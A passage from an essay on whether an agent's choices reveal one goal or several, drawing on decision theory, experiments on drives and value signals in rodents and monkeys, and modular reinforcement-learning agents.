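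A slightly different switch makes choices inconsistent. Suppose a donor takes the most generous option unless it would leave them too poor, in which case they take the most selfish one. Given a choice between donating half their savings and donating nothing, they donate half. If they can also donate everything, the most generous option would leave them too poor, so they donate nothing. The diner's choices are consistent even though the diner also has two standards.

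### Inconsistent choices from one goal

Luce and Raiffa (1957) described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. The diner fails the test because an option they don't want has changed their choice. Yet they may want only a good meal. On the economist Amartya Sen's reading, the diner infers something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu, perhaps that the kitchen can cook a good steak.

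Unreliable arithmetic can have a similar effect. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, simulated an agent that aims only to maximize its average winnings but makes random errors when calculating what a gamble is worth. They tested it on gambles from an earlier experiment by Wedell. One gamble gave an 83% chance of $12 and another a 67% chance of $15, so they were worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average. Wedell then added a decoy that had both a lower chance of winning and a smaller prize than one of the two gambles, which drew people towards that gamble. A 78% chance of $10 drew them towards the $12 gamble, and a 62% chance of $13 drew them towards the $15 gamble. People reversed their preference in this way about 20% of the time.

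An agent that calculated expected values perfectly would ignore the decoy, but one that can't trust its arithmetic can learn from comparing the gambles' probabilities and prizes. With the $10 decoy on offer, the $12 gamble ranks first for probability and second for prize, while the $15 gamble ranks last for probability and first for prize. With the $13 decoy, the $15 gamble ranks second for probability and first for prize, while the $12 gamble ranks first for probability and last for prize. Each time, the gamble that beats the decoy on both has the better pair of ranks. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* explains that someone who knew only the order of the numbers could work out which gamble was most likely to have the highest expected value.

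In the simulations, the agent never reversed its preferences when its arithmetic was perfect, and it reversed them more often as its errors grew. It also won more than an agent that relied on the faulty arithmetic alone. An agent with a single goal can therefore reverse its preferences, although people's reversals may have other causes.

Shortcuts can make a single-goal agent inconsistent too. The castaway who wanted only to be rescued had circular preferences between campsites. Her rule resembles the priority heuristic from psychology, in which people compare options on the most important attribute and move to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. According to Sripada, people tend to use such shortcuts when a few attributes are enough to identify the best option, and to weigh more attributes when they are not. The time saved may be worth an occasional circular preference.

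It is hard to tell from choices alone when people are using a shortcut. Psychologists have long argued over whether people choosing between gambles weigh probability against payoff or take the shortcut of considering one at a time. Rao, Zhou and colleagues (2011) observed in *Are Risky Choices Actually Guided by a Compensatory Process?* that both sides had cited behavioural data without settling the matter.

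### Counting the selves behind a record of choices

If one ranking can't explain an agent's choices, we can ask how many rankings would. Kalai and colleagues consider a set of N options and a record of one choice from every possible menu of those options. A collection of rankings explains the record if each choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of the rankings. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough, and that as N grows, the proportion of possible records that can be explained with fewer falls towards zero.

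The dinner example shows why N − 1 rankings are enough. Take a dish that the diner does not order from the full menu, such as chicken. Then write a ranking for each of the other dishes, with that dish at the top and chicken second:

- steak, chicken, frog's legs
- frog's legs, chicken, steak

The ranking with steak at the top explains why the diner orders steak from the full menu. The other ranking explains why they order chicken when the only alternative is steak. We haven't said what the diner would choose between frog's legs and one other dish, but the two rankings disagree about both of those menus, so one ranking or the other will fit each choice.

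With three dishes, there are 24 possible records of a diner's choices. Six of them fit a single ranking, and two rankings can explain each of the other 18. So no choices among three dishes could disprove the claim that a diner has two selves, each with its own ranking. With twenty dishes, the same claim would rule out almost all possible records. There would be more than a million menus, typically with about ten dishes each, and two rankings allow at most two different choices from any menu.

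Even the smallest number of rankings that fits a record of choices can be a poor guide to how many motives someone has. The economist Daniel McFadden mentioned people's tendency to order the second-cheapest wine on a list. One motive could explain this, if the drinker wants to spend as little as possible on a drinkable wine and assumes that the cheapest isn't. But Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining a habit of always taking the second-best from N options requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is three for a list of 8 wines and six for a list of 64. The number of rankings grows with the list, even though the drinker's motives stay the same.

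The count is even less accurate for a voter who balances two opposed considerations by always choosing the candidate in the middle of the political spectrum. With 100 potential candidates, explaining that voter's choices takes more than 40 rankings. The method can't represent a compromise because it explains each choice by a single ranking.

Ambrus and Rozen studied models that do allow compromise. Several selves each score the options, and a rule combines their scores in a way that can depend on the menu. One such rule weights each self by how much it has at stake, measured by the gap between its highest and lowest scores on the menu. Suppose a diner's appetite scores steak 10, chicken 8 and frog's legs 0, and their concern for health scores the same dishes 5, 8 and 5. When the menu is steak and chicken, appetite has a weight of 2 and health a weight of 3, so chicken wins by 40 to 35. Adding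 frog's legs raises appetite's weight to 10, and steak wins by 115 to 104. Luce and Raiffa's diner made the same choices but may have had only one goal, a good meal.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even if a researcher fully specifies the combination rule, the model typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves. An early draft, *Revealed Conflicting Preferences* (2008), states more exactly that for any rule in the class they study, some finite number of selves can explain any record of choices, though a more inconsistent record may take more selves. In a later version, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) add an assumption called scale invariance and find that, except in special cases, explaining each "mistake" takes at most five selves, so about twenty would be enough for a record with four mistakes.

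A model that sums the selves' values with fixed weights is easier to test, because a single inconsistency in the choices refutes it, regardless of the number of selves. But a record of choices that fits the model doesn't show how many selves there are.

A researcher who reports finding three selves in someone's choices has therefore told us little, unless they fixed the number of selves and the rule for combining them in advance, so that the choices could have proved the claim wrong. Even then, the selves might be one motive responding to information in the menu, as with the wine drinker.

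### Two similar candidates and a different one

Some researchers think that inconsistent choices count against a common scale of value, whatever they show about goals. One pattern they cite is the similarity effect. Suppose an employer is choosing between Ann, who has a good personality but a weak work ethic, and Bea, who has a strong work ethic but a worse personality. Then Sue applies, who is very similar to Ann but has a slightly better personality and a slightly weaker work ethic. Adding Sue tends to make employers choose Ann less often, but not Bea.

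*Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) illustrates the effect with cars. If 55% of buyers prefer car A to car B, and a car very similar to A comes on the market, the two might get 27.5% each. Car B would keep its 45% and become the most popular.

Such percentages can arise even if nobody is inconsistent. Suppose 55% of employers care only about personality and the other 45% only about work ethic. If half of the first group rank Sue above Ann, adding Sue cuts Ann's share from 55% to 27.5%, even though every employer follows a fixed ranking. Wedell's decoys are harder to explain this way, because adding an option cannot increase an existing option's share if rankings are fixed.

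In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown argue that effects like these are evidence against a common currency. Theories of choice usually explain them by assuming that a new option changes how much weight people give each attribute. But Walasek and Brown think a common currency "mandates a fixed trade-off between attribute values". If one point of work ethic is worth two points of personality, Sue's arrival should not change that ratio.

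Walasek and Brown hold that people choose by whichever specific value the context makes relevant. Suppose a university is choosing between two academics. The first scores 62 on a citation measure, and students rate their teaching 4 out of 10. The second scores 40 and 7. Walasek and Brown argue that there is no answer to whether a 22-point lead in research outweighs a 3-point lead in teaching. With only these two candidates to consider, the university has to decide based on either research or teaching, and its preference may reverse if it switches between them.

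Walasek and Brown expect context effects to disappear if an experimenter tells people which value to use, for example by asking them to choose a phone mainly for its battery life. That result would not rule out a common scale, because someone who put nearly all the weight on battery life would also choose consistently. They also cite experiments by Vlaev and colleagues in which the amount people paid for pain relief depended heavily on how much money they had. They argue that people with a common scale should find it easy to convert pain into money. But a common scale would also lead people to pay more when they have more money, if an extra dollar then matters less to them.

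Sripada's reply to such arguments, that a value scale inside the choosing process need not produce consistent choices, relies on Roe and colleagues' model, *multi-attribute decision field theory*. At any moment, the employer attends to one attribute. Each candidate gains or loses points according to how far her score on that attribute is above or below the average score of the others. The points go into a running total for each candidate, and older points gradually fade. The employer hires whoever is ahead at a deadline, or whoever first reaches a threshold. In symbols,

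P(t + 1) = F·P(t) + V(t + 1)

where P is the list of running totals, V is the latest set of gains and losses, and F determines how fast the totals fade and how strongly similar options hold each other back.

With the scores that Roe and colleagues gave their cars, Ann scores 3 for personality and 1 for work ethic, Sue scores 3.2 and 0.85, and Bea scores 1 and 3. When the employer attends to personality, Ann gains her personality score minus the average of the other two, which is 3 − (3.2 + 1)/2 = 0.9. The other gains and losses are calculated the same way.

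| Attribute in mind | Ann | Sue | Bea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | +0.90 | +1.20 | −2.10 |
| Work ethic | −0.93 | −1.15 | +2.08 |

Ann and Sue gain and lose appeal together. If the employer happens to spend longer thinking about work ethic, Bea becomes the favorite. If they spend longer on personality, Ann and Sue both move ahead of Bea, and a minor detail, such as a firm handshake, may decide between them. Sue therefore takes choices from Ann but not from Bea.

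The model totals all gains and losses on one scale, yet the weight of each attribute varies from one decision to the next because attention shifts. This answers Walasek and Brown's argument from changing weights. If attention never shifted and nothing carried over from one moment to the next, the model would rank the candidates exactly as a fixed weighted sum does.

The model doesn't show that people have such a scale, since an employer without a common scale could also switch between personality and work ethic. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter could check whether a very large advantage on one attribute makes up for a small disadvantage on another that the employer has considered for longer. It can if the employer keeps a running total, but if the employer decides by work ethic alone, no advantage in personality makes a difference.

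Neither account settles whether the employer cares about personality and work ethic only because they are good for business or also enjoys pleasant company for its own sake.

### Response times and walking paths

Researchers can learn more from behaviour if they record how people choose as well as what they choose. Lei and Solway (2022), in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, used response times to study two decision systems, one that plans ahead and one that relies on which actions were rewarded before.

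In the main version of their task, people choose between two pictures, and each picture leads to one of two further screens where they may win a point. The left picture leads to screen 1 70% of the time and to screen 2 otherwise, and the right picture does the reverse. If someone picks left, lands on screen 2 and wins, the system that relies on past rewards makes left more likely on the next choice, because left was followed by a win, while the planner makes right more likely, because right leads to screen 2 more often.

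Lei and Solway calculated how strongly each system should have preferred one picture before each choice, and used the difference to measure disagreement. If the planner favours left by 0.3 and the other system favours right by 0.1, they disagree by 0.4. Lei and Solway then fitted a model in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice. A slow choice can mean that the evidence is weak or that a cautious person has set the boundaries far apart. Using choices and response times together helps to separate these explanations.

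When the two systems favoured different pictures, the planner's influence relative to the other system fell as disagreement grew in three of the four datasets. The researchers had expected it to rise. Its influence also fell in all four datasets when the systems favoured the same picture but disagreed more about how much better it was. In three datasets, people became more cautious as disagreement increased. Most earlier studies had assumed that the brain simply adds the two systems' scores, but these results suggest a more complicated rule.

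But Lei and Solway assumed that there were two systems and did not test this. They also could not show that disagreement between the systems caused the effects. In the main version of the task, the measure of disagreement had a correlation above 0.9 with the strength of one system's preference. When they replaced disagreement with the strength of each system's preference, they got similar results. The two systems were also pursuing the same reward, like the planner and the habit system in Sripada's example.

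The goals themselves look more separate in a study of walking. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had 25 people wear virtual-reality headsets and walk across a virtual room containing a path, 12 targets and 12 obstacles. They told participants to follow the path, to follow it while avoiding the obstacles, to follow it while collecting the targets, or to do all three.

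Zhang and colleagues modelled each walker as three modules, for the path, the targets and the obstacles. An object contributes r·γᵈ to the value of a step, where r is the reward for that kind of object, d is its distance after the step, and γ determines how quickly its influence fades with distance. The model adds up the modules' contributions. When people had all three tasks, the average estimates were r = 0.18 and γ = 0.77 for targets, and r = −0.42 and γ = 0.68 for obstacles. At a distance of one unit, an obstacle therefore counts about twice as much as a target (−0.29 against 0.14). At eight units the target counts slightly more (0.022 against −0.019), so a walker might head for a distant target and swerve around an obstacle later.

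When people had all three tasks, the modular model predicted the direction of their steps in rooms it was not trained on with an average error of 28 degrees. A model without modules had an average error of 51 degrees. This is weak evidence that people have modules, because the model without modules also used a fixed discount for distance and had to learn about many more possible situations from the same small amount of data.

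A better test was whether the weights from trials with two tasks matched those from trials with all three. Zhang and colleagues took the obstacle weight from the trials with the path and obstacles, took the target weight from the trials with the path and targets, and averaged the two path weights. This gave 0.42 for obstacles, 0.18 for targets and 0.41 for the path. The weights estimated directly from the three-task trials were 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40, so adding a task did not noticeably change the relative weights of the others. This tested whether the weights were separable, but they had assumed the three modules from the start. Someone whose only goal was to do what the experimenter asked could also give each instruction a stable weight and add them up.

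People also tended to avoid the obstacles when the instructions didn't mention them, even though hitting one only made it disappear with a soft pop. This is harder to explain if they wanted only to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tendency may carry over from walking around real obstacles. It could come from a drive to avoid collisions or from a habit that once served some other goal. Both would make people swerve in the same places, so we couldn't determine which it was by recording more of their walks.

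## Experiments that change one drive or the value signal itself

In everyday life, hungry animals need food, sweet things contain sugar and water relieves thirst. An animal that wants only to survive and an animal with separate drives therefore behave in much the same way. An experimenter can separate these pairings, for example by depleting an animal's salt without depleting its energy, or by giving it a drink that is sweet but has no calories. The two animals may then behave differently, which they would rarely do if the experimenter only observed them.

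Researchers have intervened in three ways. Some changed one need and looked at which exchange rates changed, which helps locate where needs enter the value scale. Some changed the value signal itself to see whether choices changed with it. Others broke the link between a means and the end it supposedly serves, then checked whether the animal still wanted the means. This is the most direct test of whether an animal has one goal, and the hardest to carry out cleanly.

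### Measuring tastes in pulses

Shizgal and Conover worked with rats that had an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus and a tube into the mouth. When a rat touched one spout, it got a short train of electrical pulses to the brain, and when it touched the other, a pump squirted concentrated sugar solution into its mouth. A second tube drained the solution from the stomach so that the rat didn't fill up on it, just as rats don't fill up on brain stimulation.

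The squirt of sugar was always the same, but the number of pulses in the stimulation train varied from one two-minute trial to the next. A rat that had gone 17 hours without food almost always took the sugar when the train was short and the stimulation when it was long. The rat worked for intermediate trains of 34 and 38 pulses when it had no alternative, but gave them up when it could have sugar. A rat that took the stimulation whenever it was strong enough, without comparing it to anything, would have taken those trains even when sugar was available.

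Shizgal and Conover then offered the sugar and a 43-pulse train as a package. A 48-pulse train had been enough to lure the rat away from sugar alone, but luring it away from the package took 68 pulses. Pulses are not units of value, so the 20-pulse difference does not show how much value the train added. If a 68-pulse train is worth about twice as much as one in the mid-40s, the package was worth about the sum of its parts.

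The value of a taste can therefore be measured by the number of pulses a rat will accept in its place. Researchers then changed one of the rat's needs to see what else would change.

After a diuretic depleted the rats of sodium, they gave up stimulation for a weak salt solution, which they had not done when their sodium was normal. When stimulation was the only reward on offer, they worked for it about equally in both states. So the exchange rate between salt and stimulation changed because the salt had gained value.

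In another experiment, Shizgal and Conover closed the stomach drain. The rats chose between a train of stimulation pulses and the same train with sugar added. With the drain open, one rat preferred the combination throughout a 30-minute session. With it closed, that rat had lost its preference by the end, and two other rats came to prefer the stimulation alone. The rats took in about 30 ml on average in these sessions, a very large meal for a rat, yet afterwards they worked for stimulation alone much as they had before.

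These results suggest that the body's needs adjust the value of a taste before the point where the electrode acts. Shizgal and Conover add that the needs must act while the brain still distinguishes sweet from salty. If a lack of sodium acted on a value that no longer identified the taste, it would raise the value of sugar as well as salt. Suppose that sugar is worth 48 pulses to a rat, and that salt solution is worth 20 when the rat has enough sodium and 45 when it doesn't. If sugar stays at 48 when the rat lacks sodium, the need acts on salt alone. If the value of sugar rises too, the need acts on tastes in general. Shizgal and Conover left that comparison to future experiments, so they partly assumed that the effect was specific to salt. They also could not tell whether the stimulated neurons normally carry the value of tastes or belong to a separate pathway that joins the taste pathway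 later.

If a rat has separate drives, we should expect each to adjust the value of its own good at this stage, before the values are brought together. But if the rat has the single goal of survival, the signals that track its bodily needs would act at the same stage, because a lack of salt makes salt more useful for staying alive without changing the usefulness of electrical stimulation. The experiments do count against the idea that a rat's needs simply raise or lower its overall motivation, because the stimulation would then have gained or lost value along with everything else.

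### Switching on hunger

Researchers can now switch on the neurons that signal a need without depriving the animal. Mamaligas and colleagues used a drug to activate hunger-promoting neurons in five mice that had eaten as much as they liked. The mice's correct responses rose from 22% to 65% of food trials. Dopamine neurons' average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1 on a standardised scale, while their response to the water tone did not change significantly. Shizgal and Conover had assumed this kind of specific effect.

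Other interventions have been less specific. *Activation of a lateral hypothalamic-ventral tegmental circuit gates motivation* tested whether a group of hypothalamic neurons promotes motivation for food in particular. Stimulating them also made mice that had plenty of water work harder for more. In fruit flies, *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors* reports that activating one set of neurons increased water seeking and reduced feeding. If such flies had only food and water to choose from and shifted towards water, they could be thirstier, less hungry or both. Adding a third good that neither hunger nor thirst affects would help to distinguish these possibilities, as the stimulation did for the rats.

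Even a specific effect has two explanations. The drug may have strengthened a hunger drive, or it may have falsely signaled low energy to a mouse that wants only to survive. Either mouse would look for food and ignore water. But the mouse that wants only to survive might learn to distrust the signal. If the neurons fired every day in a well-fed mouse, and skipping the extra meal never harmed it, a mouse that used hunger only as information would have reason to stop responding, while a mouse with a hunger drive would still be motivated to eat.

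Hunger and thirst neurons also differ in how long their effects last. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that stimulating thirst neurons made mice that needed no water lick 508 times on average, against 3 times for controls. But an hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on how much they then drank, whereas stimulating hunger neurons in advance increased later eating. The two needs evidently affect behaviour through somewhat different mechanisms, although a single evaluator could receive one signal that responds at once and another that lags.

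### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019), Allen, Chen and colleagues recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. The thirsty mice learned that licking a spout brought water after one smell and nothing after another. They drank until they stopped responding, and the recording continued for several dozen more trials.

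When the mice were thirsty, the water smell set off activity that spread to every recorded region within about 300 milliseconds, well before the first lick. Once they were sated, the same smell produced only a brief response. About 35% of the neurons also changed their resting activity between trials as the mice became sated. When Allen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in the hypothalamus of sated mice, the mice worked for water again, and activity across the brain returned to the pattern seen during thirst.

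These mice lacked only water, so no other need was competing with thirst. This finding therefore does not show that the whole brain is organised around one goal.

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) deprived mice of both food and water and placed two spouts at equal distances from the mouth. One delivered water and the other a salted liquid food. After a smell that signalled a reward, the mouse got the reward from whichever spout it licked first.

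The 15 mice made long runs of the same choice and then switched suddenly. The lengths of the runs fitted a process with about a 6% chance of switching after each choice, which would give runs of about 16 choices on average. This pattern does not match three other ways the mice might have divided their time. A mouse that ranked its needs would satisfy one completely before starting on the other. A mouse that always served the greater need would even them out and then switch back and forth at regular intervals. A mouse that chose at random would show no pattern.

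Richman and colleagues measured each mouse's hunger and thirst by how much more food and water it went on to take before it stopped. Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. When the two needs were roughly equal, it repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time.

Four probes recorded many hundreds of neurons at once while the mice chose. In the second before the smell arrived, about 20% of the neurons already carried information about which spout the mouse would choose. Together they predicted the choice well, but less well just before a switch. The mice could not yet know whether a reward would be available, so this activity looks like a standing commitment to food or to water.

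Richman and colleagues then stimulated thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were only hungry. Sometimes a mouse switched from food to water, and sometimes it kept eating. When it switched, it tended to keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. The researchers also stimulated the same neurons while the mice waited with no spouts or smells present. On average, brain activity still moved towards the pattern that preceded water choices, but again only on some occasions.

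To explain this, they describe the brain's state as a ball in a landscape with one hollow for food and another for water. A greater need makes its hollow deeper. At each moment,

change in position = a × downhill slope + b × random noise

where a and b set the strength of the two influences. The slope tends to keep the ball in its hollow, and now and then the noise carries it over the ridge into the other one. Stimulating thirst deepens the water hollow, which makes a switch more likely without guaranteeing it. The model also predicts that a mouse should be more likely to switch the longer it waits between choices, and the mice were.

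These results suggest that hunger and thirst take turns controlling behavior, somewhat as Sherrington's reflexes do, and that whichever is in control shapes activity across much of the brain. They are hard to reconcile with an animal that adds up its current scores from scratch at each choice and takes the best option. A few minutes of recording from an animal whose drives alternate like this could look as unified as the recording from mice that were only thirsty.

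A survival-seeking mouse might also do the same. It will need both food and water before the session ends, and when both are within easy reach, it loses almost nothing by taking them in long, irregular runs. We could learn much from the order only if the order mattered to the mouse's survival. Suppose the water always disappears after five minutes and the food stays. A mouse that plans for survival should learn to drink first, even if it starts out slightly hungrier than thirsty. If it keeps eating until the water is gone, its hunger is probably driving its behavior regardless of its wider interests, or it plans poorly.

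### Pushing the value signal up or down

A different question about the value neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex is whether their signal affects choices at all. Ideally, an experimenter would stimulate only the cells that encode the value of grape juice and see whether the monkey chooses grape more often. But cells for different juices are mixed together, and an electrode activates any cells near its tip.

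Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got around this because the cells adjust their scale to the range of values on offer. Suppose a cell's firing can rise by 20 spikes a second. If apple juice ranges in value from 0 to 4, each extra spike a second represents 0.2 units, and if grape juice ranges from 0 to 10, each represents 0.5. A current that adds two spikes a second to both kinds of cell raises the apparent value of apple by 0.4 and of grape by 1. A weak current should therefore push the monkey towards whichever juice has the wider range.

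It did, in both monkeys and over 97 sessions. The shift in choices tended to be larger when the difference in range was larger. In some pairs of sessions, the researchers kept the same juices and left the electrode in place, changing only the amounts on offer. Their analyses confirmed that neither the type of juice nor the electrode's position explained the effect. Stimulation also made the monkeys respond faster, as they normally do when a choice is worth more.

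When the monkeys saw two offers one after the other, a stronger current instead pushed them away from whichever offer was on the screen during stimulation, as though it had interfered with valuing that offer. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could first compare the two, also made choices less consistent, so the current may have disrupted the comparison as well. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, later showed that weak stimulation can disrupt the comparison without changing the value of the offers.

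The evidence from rodents is more mixed. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats and found no change in their choices between goods. They had previously switched off the outer part with the same result. The method was working, because it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in a task that required more and more effort for each reward. But in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats in their task needed activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex and in a connected part of the striatum. The monkey experiments are good evidence that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex can drive choices, though animals may not depend on them in every task.

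Changing a value signal can show that it drives choices, but not what went into it. Suppose the berries and the pool are both worth 5 to an animal, and an electrode raises the value of the berries to 5.4. The animal goes to the berries whether the 5 was a forecast of hours survived or the sum of hunger and thirst, because everything downstream of the value works the same way. The same limit applies to steering a language model.

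Shizgal and Conover describe a more extreme case, in which a rat with unlimited access to strong stimulation works for it so frantically that it misses its only meal of the day. This shows how completely choice can follow a signal, even when doing so harms the body. But the electrode could be falsifying the rat's estimate of its survival just as easily as the sum of its drives, so the behavior doesn't prove that the rat lacks survival as a goal. The evidence against a survival goal would be stronger if the rat could independently detect that the stimulation was starving it and still did not adjust.

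To learn where the signal comes from, an experimenter has to change one of its inputs and also change what that input is useful for.

### Feeding an animal to fullness

Psychologists often use *devaluation* to reduce how much one outcome is worth to an animal. In *Neuronal Nicotinic Receptors Are Crucial for Tuning of E/I Balance*, for example, mice had free access to liquid saccharin, a sweetener, for an hour before a test in which they could choose it as a reward. If an animal that has had its fill of one food stops working for that food but keeps working for another, its choices depend on what the outcomes are now worth to it, since an animal acting purely from habit would keep working for both.

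Devaluation is therefore a poor way to count goals, although it is a good test for habits. Eating to fullness weakens a hunger drive, but it also makes more food less useful for survival. The result fits a single goal, pursued by means that depend on the state of the body, as well as it fits a coalition of drives. The experiment with the closed stomach drain has the same problem, because sugar was less useful to a rat that had just taken in 30 ml of it.

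When an animal is full, it needs food less, but food still helps it survive. To tell the two animals apart, the experimenter has to keep the animal hungry and make the food useless for survival.

### Sweetness without calories

Early theories of motivation, such as those of the psychologists Clark Hull and Neal Miller, held that a reward works only by reducing a need. According to *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation*, Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed the limits of this view when they found that a sweet taste with virtually no nutritional value could still act as a reward. A later experiment found that hungry and well-fed rats pressed a bar for saccharin, an artificial sweetener, at similar rates.

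The attraction to sweetness can be very strong. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, nearly all the rats preferred saccharin to intravenous cocaine, and they still did when the rewards took more effort to get. Some rats switched to saccharin after developing a strong preference for the cocaine lever, so a leftover habit does not explain their choice.

These rats may want sweetness for its own sake, but an animal that sought only survival would also work for saccharin if it falsely believed that anything sweet contains calories. The control is to let the animal learn that saccharin has none. Pelloux, Meffre and colleagues (2014) came close to running this control in *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, although they mainly studied how damage to that small, deep brain structure affects emotion. Their food-restricted rats could press one lever for saccharin or another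 for glucose, which is less sweet but contains calories. At first the rats preferred saccharin, even when the glucose concentration was doubled.

The researchers then gave the rats only glucose overnight, with no other food, and only saccharin the next night. This gave the rats a chance to learn which drink fed them. The rats then had five more days of choices, and the researchers ran the whole sequence five times.

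In the five undamaged rats, the preference for saccharin shrank but did not disappear. They switched to glucose only when the researchers removed the limit on choices and let them continue for 40 minutes. A drive for sweetness alone would not have produced this switch, so calories clearly mattered to these rats, and they could learn which drink provided them.

The preference that remained in the short sessions is harder to interpret. A rat could make 20 choices at 0.1 ml each, so one that always chose glucose at the highest concentration got only 0.16 g of sugar, compared with a daily ration of 14 g of food. With so little sugar available, a small liking for sweetness could decide the choice. A survival-seeker had no reason to favour the sweeter drink once it knew that the drink was useless, but the rats may not have fully learned this. Pelloux and colleagues think the long sessions changed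 the rats' choices because they could experience the calories directly while choosing. The result suggests that sweetness has some value of its own, but with only five rats it doesn't settle the question.

Rats with damage to the subthalamic nucleus switched to glucose sooner. Another group with the same damage made fewer of the tongue movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant. The damage seems to have weakened the appeal of sweetness but not the response to calories, which suggests that the two contribute separately. *Calorie seeking, but not hedonic response, contributes to hyperphagia* also supports this. It reports that mice with a mutation that models Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder that causes overeating, licked saccharin only a third as much as ordinary mice but drank as much sugar. Their pattern of licking gave no sign that they liked the taste of saccharin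 less.

In *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012) compared taste and nutrition in several tasks. Taste alone created a preference and increased consumption. But without nutrition it was a much weaker reward, and animals did not come to work harder for it as they did for sugar. An animal with a single goal could behave this way if it slowly learned that the taste did not bring nutrition. The same result would also occur if the animal had one drive for sweetness and another for calories, and only sugar satisfied both.

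### Calories without sweetness

If taste is only a means to calories, an animal should want calories just as much when they come without taste. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reviews experiments in which rats could press a bar to send nutrients straight to the stomach. In some, the rats learned to press only when each infusion came with a taste of saccharin, and saccharin alone was not enough either. In others, they pressed, but only for about 30% of the calories they would normally eat.

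Part of this may be because food in the stomach takes effect slowly, so a rat could have trouble connecting a press with its benefit. The delay doesn't explain another result in the same review. Hungry rats that expected milk in the stomach walked slowly to the place where they would get it, while rats that expected to drink the milk ran. The rats that walked had also learned that milk was coming, but they were less eager for it.

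Calories have some value to mice even without taste. Scientific American reports on mice with a mutation that left them unable to taste sweetness. Unlike ordinary mice, they did not at first prefer sugar solution to water. After six days of alternating access to the two, they drank significantly more of the sugar solution. Neither taste nor calories, then, seems to get all its value from the other, which is evidence against the animal wanting only calories or only sweetness. But an animal that wants to survive could still treat both as signs of good food, and trust the combination more than either alone.

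The false-belief explanation can accommodate much of this evidence if the belief is resistant enough to change. Perhaps evolution fixed the assumption that sweet things are nourishing, so experience with saccharin cannot alter it. But if an assumption cannot change with evidence and does nothing except make the animal seek sweetness, it fits the definition of a drive for sweetness. A belief in any useful sense should also affect other behaviour. For instance, a rat that believes saccharin is food should eat less after consuming it.

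Aoyama and Nagano (2020), in *Effects of Saccharin Consumption on Operant Responding for Sugar Reward*, provide part of a test. For three weeks they gave one group of rats saccharin-sweetened yogurt on some days and plain yogurt on others, and gave another group only plain yogurt. The saccharin group ate more of their ordinary food and gained more weight. Aoyama and Nagano suggest that saccharin may weaken a learned tendency to feel full after eating something sweet. If so, the rats had stopped treating sweetness as a reliable sign of calories, at least when deciding how much to eat.

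The missing step is to take rats whose eating shows that they no longer treat sweetness as a sign of nourishment, and test whether they will perform a new action to get saccharin when they are hungry and could get real food for the same effort. The action has to be new so that old habits cannot explain it, and the amounts have to be large enough that a rat choosing saccharin gives up a meaningful part of its daily food. If the rats still chose saccharin, it would be hard to describe them as seeking survival and mistaking saccharin for food.

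## Artificial agents built with one goal or several

We can test a method for counting goals on an artificial agent, because a programmer chose the agent's rewards and decided how many learners it contains. Experiments on rats don't allow this check, since nobody knows how many goals a rat has. A method that fails to recover the programmer's design is unlikely to do better with an animal.

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which each action brings a numerical reward. Many learn *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then continues in a particular way. The agent multiplies each later reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 after two steps.

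### Subagents that report to an arbitrator

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a complex agent built from simpler subagents. Each subagent has its own reward and learns its own Q-values. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action, much as an animal might add up its drives, and picks the action with the highest sum.

This division can make learning much easier. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. There are 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 ways to place the rabbit, the food and the wolf. A subagent that only looks for food can ignore the wolf, which leaves 25 × 25 = 625 ways to place the rabbit and the food.

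Whether the sum is correct depends on what each subagent assumes about later actions. Under the learning rule Sarsa, a subagent updates its Q-values using the action that the whole agent takes next. Under Q-learning, it uses the next action that would bring that subagent the most reward. Russell and Zimdars show that Sarsa subagents lead to the best behaviour for the agent as a whole, while Q-learning subagents do not.

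The Sarsa subagents' sum is correct because they all predict the same future. If the agent is going to collect 3 units of food and 2 of water, one subagent predicts 3 and the other predicts 2. Their sum is 5, which is what a single learner with a reward for both would predict. The totals still match when the future is uncertain, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

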